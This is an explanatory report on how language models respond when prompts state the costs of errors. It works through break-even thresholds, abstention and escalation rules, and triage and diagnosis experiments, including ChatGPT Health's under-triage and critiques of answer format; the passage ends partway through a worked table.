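# Whether language models adjust their recommendations when prompts state costs and risk tolerances

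## How stated costs should change a decision, and how that is tested

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written prompts. People ask these models for facts and also for recommendations, such as whether a patient should go to an emergency department, whether an applicant should get a loan, or how much of a client's savings to put into shares. A recommendation depends on how likely the possible outcomes are and how much each one matters. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes two clinicians who agree on the probability of an emergency but make different recommendations because they weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral differently.

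A user can put such weights into the prompt, for example by writing that a missed emergency is ten times as serious as a wasted visit, that a client accepts large losses for a higher expected return, or that safety comes before autonomy. These statements are not evidence about the patient or the market, so they should not change the estimated probabilities, but in some cases they should change the recommendation. For stated error costs, decision theory (the mathematics of choice under uncertainty) determines exactly when the recommendation should change, and experimenters test models against that standard.

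### The break-even probability

Suppose there are two options, acting and holding back, and acting is right only if some event is true. Acting when the event is false is a false alarm, with cost c_FP (for "false positive"). Holding back when the event is true is a miss, with cost c_FN (for "false negative"). Correct choices cost nothing. If p is the probability of the event, then acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p and holding back goes wrong with probability p. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, write the two expected costs, meaning the average costs over many such cases, as follows:

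expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of holding = p × c_FN

Setting these equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The break-even probability is the probability of a real case at which acting and holding have the same expected cost. Acting has the lower expected cost above that probability, and holding does below it. The break-even probability depends only on the cost ratio R, which is the stated cost of a missed case divided by the stated cost of a false alarm, and it equals 1/(1 + R).

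A patient with a 30% chance of an emergency should go to the emergency department at a cost ratio of 5:1, where the break-even probability is 1/6, or 0.167. The same patient should not go at 1:1 or 1:5, where the break-even probabilities are 0.5 and 0.833. The table shows this calculation for the seven ratios in the triage experiment by Yamin and colleagues, counting the less costly error as one unit, and adds a second patient with a 98% chance of an emergency.

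| Cost ratio (miss : false alarm) | Break-even probability | Cost of referring at 30% | Cost of holding at 30% | Right choice at 30% | Right choice at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 0.010 | 0.7 | 30 | refer | refer |
| 10:1 | 0.091 | 0.7 | 3 | refer | refer |
| 5:1 | 0.167 | 0.7 | 1.5 | refer | refer |
| 1:1 | 0.500 | 0.7 | 0.3 | hold | refer |
| 1:5 | 0.833 | 3.5 | 0.3 | hold | refer |
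| 1:10 | 0.909 | 7 | 0.3 | hold | refer |
| 1:100 | 0.990 | 70 | 0.3 | hold | hold |

At 5:1, referral is right even though the first patient probably has no emergency. When error costs are unequal, the best decision can go against the more likely outcome. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommended estimating the probabilities first, then computing the best decision from the probabilities and the costs. In Elkan's example, a bank that follows this procedure may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also noted that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, leaves the best decision unchanged. The best choices are therefore the same whether a prompt states costs of $500 and $100 or costs of 5 and 1.

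Some prompts give rewards instead of costs. An option's cost in each state of the world is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. In a loan example from Elkan, a repaid loan earns the bank 1, a default loses it 5, and a refusal earns it nothing. Refusing therefore costs 1 if the applicant would repay, and lending costs 5 if the applicant would default. The bank should refuse once the chance of default reaches 1/6.

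### Abstaining and escalating

Other experiments use exam questions, and the model may abstain, which means declining to answer for a score of zero. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, award one point for a correct answer and deduct a penalty of k points for a wrong one. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c) × k. That is at least zero when

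c ≥ k / (1 + k)

so a penalty of 1 calls for 50% confidence, a penalty of 9 for 90%, and a penalty of 100 for about 99%. The break-even rule has only changed its labels here. Answering counts as acting, a wrong answer is a false alarm that costs k, and abstaining on a question one would have got right is a miss that costs the forgone point.

One can also start from the confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that exam instructions name a confidence target t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (They print a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would correspond to 67%.)

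*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) varies both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one, using four-option questions on which a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. With 3 points for a correct answer and 1 point off for a wrong one, a blind guess breaks even. With 8 points for a correct answer and 1 off for a wrong one, answering is better than refusing at any confidence above 11%, so the model should always answer, even if it has to guess. With 1 point for a correct answer and 8 off for a wrong one, it should answer only when it is at least 89% sure.

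To escalate is to hand the decision to a person, and this costs something every time, because the person has to spend time on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare that certain cost with the expected cost of acting alone, which is the chance of being wrong times the cost of an error. Acting is right when

chance of being correct ≥ 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

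If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the model should act on its own prediction when that prediction is at least 75% likely to be right.

The number four can imply different thresholds in different settings. A penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, with free abstention, requires 80% confidence to answer. The threshold is lower in the escalation setting because escalating carries a penalty of one unit, so an error is only three units worse than asking for help. In the triage setting, where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 20%. A model that has learned "4:1 means be careful" without working out which error is worse can get all three wrong.

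### Three demands on a model

A model that follows the rule must meet three requirements, and it can meet one while failing another. First, when misses become relatively more costly, it should refer more patients, or at least no fewer. Second, its choices should shift by the right amount, switching from holding to referring at the break-even probability. A shift in the right direction that is smaller than the stated costs require is a damped response. Third, the probability it reports should not change when only the costs change. If it does, that is a belief shift, a term that describes a change in a reported number and implies nothing about an inner life.

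A model can satisfy all of this without changing its choice. The 98% patient in the table is above the break-even probability at both 10:1 and 1:10, so referring this patient is correct both times. At 1:100 the break-even probability is 99%, and referring the same patient would be wrong. The share of answers that change between two prompts is therefore a poor score unless one also knows how many should have changed.

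The final choice also doesn't always show what went wrong. Suppose a model doesn't refer the 30% patient at 5:1. If it still puts the probability at 30%, it has misapplied the costs, since 30% is well above the 16.7% threshold for referral. If it now puts the probability at 10%, its choice is consistent with that estimate, and the error is a belief shift. A belief shift can also accompany a correct choice. A model might raise the probability to 60% because misses carry a high penalty, and then correctly refer the patient, but a doctor who reads the 60% as a medical estimate would be misinformed. Yamin and colleagues built their measures around this distinction between misapplied costs and shifted beliefs. Models can also choose badly when their probabilities are stable. Wang and colleagues found that reported confidence barely moved as penalties rose, which is correct, but that models still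 answered nearly every question.

### The basic test

The triage experiment shows the usual design. Yamin and colleagues give the model a written case and ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs, thresholds or later actions. The model's answer is the elicited probability. In fresh queries, they present the same case and ask for a recommendation, once with no stated priority and once for each cost ratio. They state the ratio in ordinary language, for example that failing to send a patient who needs emergency care is ten times as serious as sending one who does not. They then apply the rule to the elicited probability and each stated ratio to find the correct choice, and compare the model's choice with it.

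The separate queries matter because asking for a probability can influence the decision that follows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that studies of human subjects have this problem. With a language model, an experimenter can avoid it by opening a new context with no record of the earlier answer. To detect a belief shift, though, the experimenter needs a second probability, given alongside the decision. In their training study, Yamin and colleagues therefore ask for the probability twice, first from the evidence alone and then together with the choice.

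Those two numbers will differ somewhat even if the costs have no effect, because models usually draw their answers with some randomness. Yamin and colleagues average five probabilities from the evidence-only query and compare the average with a single probability from the decision query. If σ_A is the standard deviation of one evidence-only answer and σ_C is that of one decision-time answer, chance alone should produce an average gap of about √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5). If both standard deviations are five percentage points, this gap is about 4.4 points. Only a gap larger than the one expected from chance counts as a sign of a belief shift.

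All of this assumes that a model's stated probability is related to how it chooses, but Wang and colleagues concede that a model's internal estimate might fit its choices better than the number it writes down. In medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that a model's choice helped predict the true diagnosis even after they accounted for its stated probability. The choices therefore reflected some information missing from the stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each case and inferred a single underlying degree of belief from the answers. For the best models, one plain probability report achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. It did much worse for weak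 models. Misapplied costs are therefore the likelier explanation when a strong model's choice conflicts with its stated probability, whereas with a weak model the probability itself may be wrong.

### Reading a cost ratio off choices

Experimenters can also use the rule in reverse to infer the cost ratio that a model's choices imply. For example, if five patients have elicited probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and a model refers the last three when the prompt states no priority, its threshold lies between 15% and 30%. A break-even probability of p corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − p)/p, so the model chooses as if a miss were between 2.3 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio that best fits the choices is called the recovered cost ratio. When the prompt states no priority, this ratio is the model's default trade-off.

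Now the prompt states a ratio of 10:1, and the model refers the 15% patient as well. The probability at which it starts referring patients has moved to between 5% and 15%. That range fits any ratio from 5.7:1 to 19:1, so the response is consistent with full adjustment to the stated 10:1. If the prompt then states 100:1 and the model still does not refer the 5% patient, the response is damped, because the break-even probability has dropped to about 1%.

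A model may choose inconsistently, referring one patient at 20% but not another at 25%. Researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to all the choices and look for the probability at which the model acts half the time. They need the elicited probabilities to do this because the same choice can fit quite different costs if the underlying probability is different, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* The cases also need to cover a range of probabilities. If every patient is near 1% or 99%, almost any cost ratio explains the choices equally well.

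### Sensitivity, false alarms and calibration

Judging the quality of the decisions, unlike making the comparisons above, requires knowing which patients really had an emergency. For this, researchers use doctors' verdicts or recorded outcomes. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the model refers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies that it refers. Lowering the referral threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either.

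A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, explains that the lower left corner means never raising the alarm, the upper right means always raising it, and the upper left means perfect classification. A model that responds properly to stated costs moves along its curve towards the upper right as misses become more costly. How far it should move depends on both the cost ratio and how common emergencies are. In an example from the paper, put here in triage terms, non-emergencies outnumber emergencies five to one. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, an extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate is worth accepting only if it raises sensitivity by at least five points. If a miss is 25 times as costly as a false alarm, a gain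 of a fifth of a point is enough.

The area under the curve, AUROC, measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration is a different property and measures how closely reported probabilities match how often the events occur. In the weather example that Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, if forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%.

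A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. If it halves every probability, its ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a patient's 30% probability becomes 15%, which is too low for referral at a 5:1 cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on triage ranked well but were poorly calibrated. For escalation, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that a constant bias in confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. For example, a model that overstates its chances by ten points and aims for a 75% threshold will act once its true chances reach 65%. It makes poor decisions even though it applies the stated costs correctly. When a model ranks well but its probabilities are wrong, Elkan suggested finding a threshold that works by trying different ones on past data.

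### How strict the standard is

When a prompt states the costs of errors, there is one right choice for any given probability, except in a tie. This assumes that the stated costs capture all the harm and that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and receiving its average value for certain. Smolin and Wilder describe the same decision as a threshold of 20%, as a miss that costs four times as much as a false alarm, and as a bet that gains four points or loses one. A risk-neutral decision-maker would make the same choice under all three descriptions. Smolin and Wilder point out that if a model bets only at better odds, it may be risk-averse, which is not obviously an error.

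A stated risk tolerance determines the right choice less precisely than stated costs do. Suppose a client can have $100 for certain or a 50% chance of $250. The gamble is worth $125 on average, but whether a cautious client should take it depends on their utility function, a formula for how much each sum is worth to them. If worth grows with the square root of money, the certain $100 scores 10 and the gamble about 7.9, so the client should decline. If worth grows more nearly in proportion to money, the gamble can score higher. "Moderate risk tolerance" is compatible with either function, so an experimenter has to assume one before calling an answer correct. Even without that assumption, the experimenter can reasonably expect a model not to recommend a more cautious portfolio when the client's stated tolerance is higher.

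A value priority, such as an instruction that safety should outweigh autonomy, constrains choices least. It clearly favours the safer option when the gain in safety is large and the loss of autonomy is small. It makes no difference when one option is better for both safety and autonomy. It does not settle how much autonomy a slight gain in safety is worth, unless the prompt adds numerical weights or makes the ranking absolute. An experimenter can check whether choices move towards the favoured value, but cannot calculate how many should move, because there is no break-even point.

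## Emergency triage with stated costs for missed and unnecessary referrals

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that answers health questions and advises people how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days on clinician-written patient cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The service sent 31 of 64 emergency cases (48%) to the emergency department, and for the other 33 it typically advised seeing a doctor within one to two days. It also sent about 10% of non-emergency cases to the emergency department.

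A system can miss an emergency because it underestimates its probability, or because it estimates the probability reasonably but applies too high a threshold. Yamin and colleagues reused the cases to find out which had happened, and also tested whether models change their threshold when a prompt states the cost of each error.

### The cases behind the 48% figure

Ramaswamy and colleagues prepared 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave test results, vital signs or examination findings, and the other gave only symptoms and history. They wrote 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, 960 prompts in total, changing the patient's race and sex and sometimes adding an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might bias the judgement of urgency. Three doctors set the correct answers on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48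 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Only four vignettes had the emergency department as the single correct answer. They described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without measurements. Each vignette had 16 variants, making 64 emergencies in total. ChatGPT Health missed 33 of these, including 28 asthma variants. If it had referred every asthma variant and changed nothing else, it would have caught 92% of emergencies instead of 48%. Later in January the team tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the service referred all 128 variants correctly. A reviewer wrote in the peer review file of Ramaswamy and colleagues that 960 prompts overstate the size of the test if the variations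 hardly affect the answers.

The false alarms also came from a narrow group. The published error rates imply about 50 emergency referrals among 512 non-emergency variants, nearly all for patients whose correct answers included a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health therefore differed from the doctors on which patients needed care that day and which could wait until the next, and it erred in both directions.

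### The steering experiment

For their main analysis, Yamin and colleagues removed 384 borderline variants, for which the doctors had accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24–48 hours, leaving 576 variants, including 64 emergencies. A larger analysis of 1,248 variants restored the borderline variants, counting them as emergencies, and added the 128 textbook emergencies and 160 variants about suicidal thoughts, for a total of 640 emergencies and 608 non-emergencies.

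The team tested six models: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. Each ran at three reasoning settings, which control how much intermediate work a model does before it answers, for 18 configurations in total. The lowest setting was no reasoning for DeepSeek, minimal or none for the GPT models, and low for Claude, so no Claude configuration ran with reasoning switched off.

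Every configuration reported a probability for each case and, in a separate query, made a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department immediately. One version of the decision query stated no priority, and seven each stated a cost ratio, ranging from 1:100 to 100:1.

The example prompt that Yamin and colleagues print is close to a textbook exercise, although they describe these statements as ordinary language. They assign a cost of 10 to "a missed emergency (false negative)" and a cost of 1 to an unnecessary visit, tell the model that it has training in decision analysis, and ask for the choice that "minimizes the expected cost". The experiment did not test vaguer instructions, such as a clinic writing "when in doubt, send them in", which would give a model much less information.

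### Good rankings and varied defaults

All the models ranked patients well. On the main set, AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 for the models that Yamin and colleagues compare in their main results. The choice of cases raised these scores, because the main set leaves out the patients the doctors were unsure about. Also, 288 of its 512 non-emergencies needed nothing faster than an appointment in the next few weeks, and a model can easily rank such patients below someone with ketoacidosis. On the larger set, which includes the borderline cases, AUROC across the 18 configurations fell to between 0.86 and 0.94.

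When the prompt stated no priority, the other models in the main comparison caught 94–100% of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health had often missed, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. Yamin and colleagues also used all 1,248 variants to infer each configuration's default trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. All the defaults favored avoiding missed emergencies, some moderately and others strongly. They differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so a hospital that changed only the reasoning setting could unintentionally change its referral policy.

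A model whose default favours safety may still refer few patients, because the default applies to the model's own probability estimates, which may be too low. Suppose a model refers anyone it gives more than a 20% chance of having an emergency, which implies that it treats a missed emergency as four times as bad as an unnecessary referral. It would still keep a patient with a severe asthma attack at home if it put that chance at 15%. A hospital would therefore need to know both the recovered cost ratio and the share of emergencies the model catches.

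There is also no single default that would suit everyone. For example, *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under several sets of costs. One set, for places with ample referral capacity, assigns a cost of 50 to treating an emergency locally. Another, for places where hospitals are nearly full, assigns a cost of 8 to sending a patient to hospital who could have been treated locally. The prompt is always the same and does not mention these costs, so the benchmark can show which health system a model's default behaviour suits, but not whether the model would adapt if told the costs. Yamin and colleagues recommend that when a user's priorities are missing, a system either ask for them or apply a default that favours safety and disclose that it has done so.

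### How far stated costs moved the choices

When the prompt stated a cost ratio, most configurations referred more patients as misses became more costly and fewer as unnecessary visits did, but the size of the shift varied. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even at its lowest setting. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly changed their referrals. Their recovered cost ratios stayed high whatever the prompt stated, so they kept referring patients at low probabilities even when the prompt made unnecessary visits the worse error.

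Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 responded too weakly to the stated cost ratios at every reasoning setting. Their recovered ratios covered a narrower range than the stated ones, and the gap was largest at extremes such as 1:10 and 100:1.

The effect of damping depends on how patients' probabilities of needing referral are distributed. Suppose a model is told that the cost ratio of missed to unnecessary referrals is 100:1 but behaves as if it were 30:1. It refers patients above a probability of 3.2% instead of 1%, so it makes the wrong choice only for patients between those thresholds. If the same model is told 1:10 and behaves as if the ratio were 1:3, it refers patients above 75% instead of 91%. A large gap between two ratios can therefore correspond to a small range of probabilities, and it would have little effect in a clinic with few patients in that range.

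The recovered ratios describe the choices fairly well. Yamin and colleagues found that, for each configuration and stated ratio, a single threshold applied to the elicited probabilities generally matched 80% to 100% of the decisions. Their experiment cannot detect belief shifts, however, because they did not elicit a second probability alongside the decision.

For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, the model closest to ChatGPT Health, ratios of 5:1 and 10:1 raised the share of emergencies caught on the main set "by roughly 50%" without adding unnecessary referrals. This could mean a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. Starting from ChatGPT Health's 48%, the first would give 72% and the second 98%. On the larger set, the gain was roughly 30%, with the same ambiguity, and unnecessary referrals rose slightly.

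Either reading needs care because the main set has only four emergency vignettes. A model that started to refer both asthma vignettes in all their variants would gain up to 50 percentage points by changing its decision about one illness. The comparison between stated and recovered ratios covers 78 vignettes. It uses the model's own probabilities as the standard, so it does not depend on how doctors labelled the asthma cases.

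### Stating the threshold instead of the costs

To follow a stated cost ratio, a model has to convert it into a break-even probability, estimate the patient's risk and compare the two. Yamin and colleagues also tried prompts that state the break-even probability directly. One, for example, instructs the model to answer yes if the probability of needing emergency care is at least 0.09 and no if it is lower. The five thresholds they tested, 0.09, 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 and 0.91, correspond to the cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:10.

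The results were similar when the prompt gave the threshold directly. Configurations with reasoning generally applied it, while those without reasoning kept using a narrow range of low thresholds even as the stated one rose to 0.91. Because the prompt supplied the threshold, the weaker configurations' errors probably didn't come from calculating it from the costs. More likely, they failed to compare it with their own estimate of the risk. The yes-or-no format left no room to write down that estimate before answering, which may be why reasoning helped so much.

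### Applying a threshold outside the model

A hospital can also leave the referral decision to ordinary software. The model reports only the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and the software refers every patient above a fixed cut-off. To set the cut-off, the hospital's clinicians review a modest number of local cases, decide which patients needed emergency care, and choose how many unnecessary referrals each miss should count as, say, five. The software tries different cut-offs on those cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

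This method tolerates poor calibration because the cut-off is fitted to the probabilities the model reports. Suppose again that a model halves every probability and the clinicians want a ratio of 5:1. With enough reviewed cases, the fitted cut-off will be near 8.3%, half the usual 16.7%. If the hospital instead writes 5:1 into the prompt, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will miss patients whose true risk is between 16.7% and 33%.

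The hospital could also correct the prompt. A cut-off of 8.3% corresponds to a ratio of 11:1, so the hospital could state 11:1 to get 5:1. Yamin and colleagues treat a corrected prompt and an external cut-off as two ways to carry out the same policy. The corrected prompt's effect still depends on how closely the model follows it, and a Claude model that responds too weakly to the stated ratio might need an even higher one. An external cut-off avoids this problem because software only has to compare two numbers. Yamin and colleagues also mention fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task.

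Calibration is also a concern for newer models. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models on 453 conversations about emergency referral and reports average gaps of about 7 to 14 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Gaps of this size matter most at high cost ratios. At 10:1, the referral threshold is only 9%, so an error of seven points can lead to the wrong recommendation for many patients.

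An external cut-off works only while the model ranks patients well and its numbers keep the same relation to real outcomes. A new model version or a different mix of patients can change that relation, and the hospital then has to review new cases. Yamin and colleagues chose their cut-offs using the same labels they scored them against, so their results show the best that a fixed cut-off could have achieved on these vignettes. Results would probably be somewhat worse on new patients, particularly because the main set contains so few distinct emergencies.

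### How much the threshold explains about ChatGPT Health

Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage reflected an implicit preference against referral rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The service's documented model, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, produced probabilities that ranked the emergencies well.

They concede that the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. If ChatGPT Health had applied one threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities, its results would lie on GPT-5-mini's ROC curve, but they lie below it. Readers can check this from the published numbers. With an area of 0.95, that curve must reach a sensitivity of at least 50% at a 10% false-alarm rate, whatever its shape, and ChatGPT Health reached 48%. A curve of ordinary shape would be well above 50% at that point. Part of the shortfall therefore came from inconsistent decisions or from worse probabilities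 inside the product, and stating a cost ratio would not remove that part by shifting the threshold alone. The gap was much smaller on the larger set.

The team also could not rerun the service, because OpenAI had withdrawn the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested and had not disclosed its system prompt, the company's standing instructions that precede a user's message. Of the models in the experiment, GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning agreed best with the service's published answers. This supports using GPT-5-mini for the comparison but cannot show what the hidden instructions contributed. The 48% does not describe the current product, because OpenAI began offering a successor to users in the United States in July 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The models now in use include GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, according to Fierce Healthcare's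 *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

The two experiments also used different answer formats. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered four levels of care, while Yamin and colleagues offered only yes or no. With four levels, a cautious model can send an emergency patient to a doctor the next day, which the binary analysis counts as a missed emergency. The yes-or-no format removes that option, so the model has to choose between the emergency department and not going there immediately. Changing the answer format could therefore change how many emergencies a model catches, even if no costs were stated.

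### Answer format as a rival explanation

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, attribute much of the measured failure to that format. The original prompt forbade clarifying questions and required a single letter from A to D, a short explanation and a confidence score. They first wrote their own asthma case and posed it 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times in free text. When required to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

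The pattern reversed when the researchers tested the original vignettes. They ran one variant of each through six models, twice per model, and compared the original prompt with rewrites in a patient's own words. The table shows their results for the four emergencies alongside those of ChatGPT Health. Two language-model judges converted the free-text answers to letters, and the table gives the first judge's counts.

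| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health: missed of 16 | Six models, original prompt: missed of 12 | Six models, patient's words, free text: missed of 12 | Six models, patient's words, one letter: missed of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

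Averaged over both judges, the six models missed 17% of the emergencies with the original prompt, 50% in free text and 21% when they had to answer the patient's message with one letter. The judges scored every free-text miss as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. A four-level scale cannot represent such conditional advice, which appeared in 34 of the 48 free-text answers on the emergency cases.

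The labels are open to dispute. A clinician who audited a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, necessarily belonged in the emergency department. If that clinician is right, most of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses were defensible advice. But one clinician's view of a small sample is not conclusive, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines for their label. In the version with measurements, they point to low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and poor airflow as signs of impending respiratory failure.

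Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't show whether a difference between formats comes from a changed recommendation or from the way the judges scored it, because the model gave a fresh answer in each format. They tested several companies' underlying models but not ChatGPT Health. In an earlier version of the paper, they blamed the format and "not model capability", but the current title uses "not only". They also dropped the general claim that natural conversation improves triage performance, because 78.7% of free-text answers were acceptable across all 60 vignettes, compared with 81.8% for the original prompt.

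Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered similar objections in their replies to the reviewers. They said they had deliberately forced a choice to make answers easy to compare, and acknowledged that they had tested no other wording. They accepted that open-ended conversation might produce more hedged advice, but argued that the service would probably do no better in practice because real patients give messier information than a vignette. The later experiment gives that argument little support for these models. When limited to a one-letter answer, the models did slightly better on messages in a patient's own words (84.4% acceptable) than on the original prompt. However, those messages still contained every fact in the vignette, and a real patient might leave some out.

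OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in the real world. The company told Medical Economics that the service was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This objection is plausible because conditional advice was frequent in the free text, but that does not show that longer conversations would have caught the missed emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this with scripted patient replies.

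Evidence from the internal activity of smaller models partly fits both explanations. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. A simple classifier could use a model's activity over the case description to tell emergency cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, whichever answer format followed. The signal was weaker just before the model produced its answer letter. This suggests that the models represented the urgency internally and that the problem arose in turning it into an answer. Yamin and colleagues also place the main problem after the assessment of risk, but they attribute it to how the models weigh errors. Among the three small models, free text improved accuracy for the smallest and lowered it for the other two, though one of those drops could have been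 due to chance.

Yamin and colleagues kept the yes-or-no question the same while they changed the stated costs, so the format cannot explain the shifts between ratios. The format explanation does weaken the inference from those shifts to ChatGPT Health, whose answers came from a four-level prompt with no stated costs. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to state the same cost ratios in both formats and check whether the four-level prompt still produces misses at 10:1.

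## Medical diagnosis with stated costs for false alarms, misses and deferral

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order more tests instead of deciding at once. The triage experiment by Yamin and colleagues did not allow this, because the model had to answer yes or no. In May 2026 Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder reported an experiment in which the model could diagnose the condition as present, diagnose it as absent, or defer. With this third option, a prompt has to state the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a deferral, and the researchers have to infer more than one cost ratio from the model's choices.

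### Four diagnostic tasks

The first task was to say whether a patient had moderate or worse structural heart disease, given demographic details and findings from heart tracings and ultrasound. The data came from more than 100,000 patient encounters at Columbia University Medical Center. The second was to recognise diabetes or prediabetes from answers to a large US health survey. The third was to say whether a child had a fever above a set temperature, and the fourth was to say whether a crying infant had colic. For the last two tasks, the team used Bayesian networks (models of how symptoms and causes depend on each other) built by a paediatric specialist.

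In all four tasks, the researchers could calculate a reference probability for each patient description. They tested DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings. All three models came out in 2025, before most of the models in the triage experiment.

As in the triage experiment, the team asked the model for the probability and the decision in separate queries. The decision query asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient and which decision it would make if it had to. The researchers counted a "no" to the first question as a deferral and otherwise took the second answer as the diagnosis. In the steering condition, the decision query also listed the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a deferral.

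### Recovering costs from three-way choices

The estimation starts from the expected cost of each option under the elicited probability p. As in the two-option rule, diagnosing the condition has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and ruling it out has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Deferring costs c_D whether or not the patient has the condition. Deferral is therefore the best option when p is between c_D / c_FN and 1 − c_D / c_FP. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4 and a deferral costs 0.5. A model should rule the condition out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. If deferral cost more than 0.8, it would never be the best option, and a single threshold of 20% would replace the two. This is the break-even probability for a 4:1 cost ratio with two options.

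Real choices don't follow such thresholds perfectly, so the researchers used a logit model, which economists often use to describe noisy choices. It assumes that cheaper options are more likely but not certain:

probability of choosing an option = exp(−λ × its expected cost) / (sum of the same term over all three options)

λ measures how closely the choices follow the expected costs. In the example, the expected costs for a patient with a 30% chance of disease are 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. With λ = 2, the predicted chances of these choices are 35%, 13% and 52%. With λ = 10, the chance of deferring rises to 88%.

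This method can recover only the ratios between costs, because doubling all three costs and halving λ leaves every product in the formula, and so every predicted choice, unchanged. For example, no set of choices can distinguish costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 from costs of 2, 8 and 1. The team therefore reported two ratios, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm and the cost of a deferral relative to a false alarm.

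The last step is to find the costs that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The table compares two candidate costs of a miss using three invented patients, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1, the cost of deferral to 0.5 and λ to 2. The expected costs shown are for the first candidate.

| Elicited probability | Cost of diagnosing | Cost of ruling out | Cost of deferring | Observed choice | Chance of that choice if a miss costs 4 | Chance of that choice if a miss costs 1 |
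|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | rule out | 0.56 | 0.64 |
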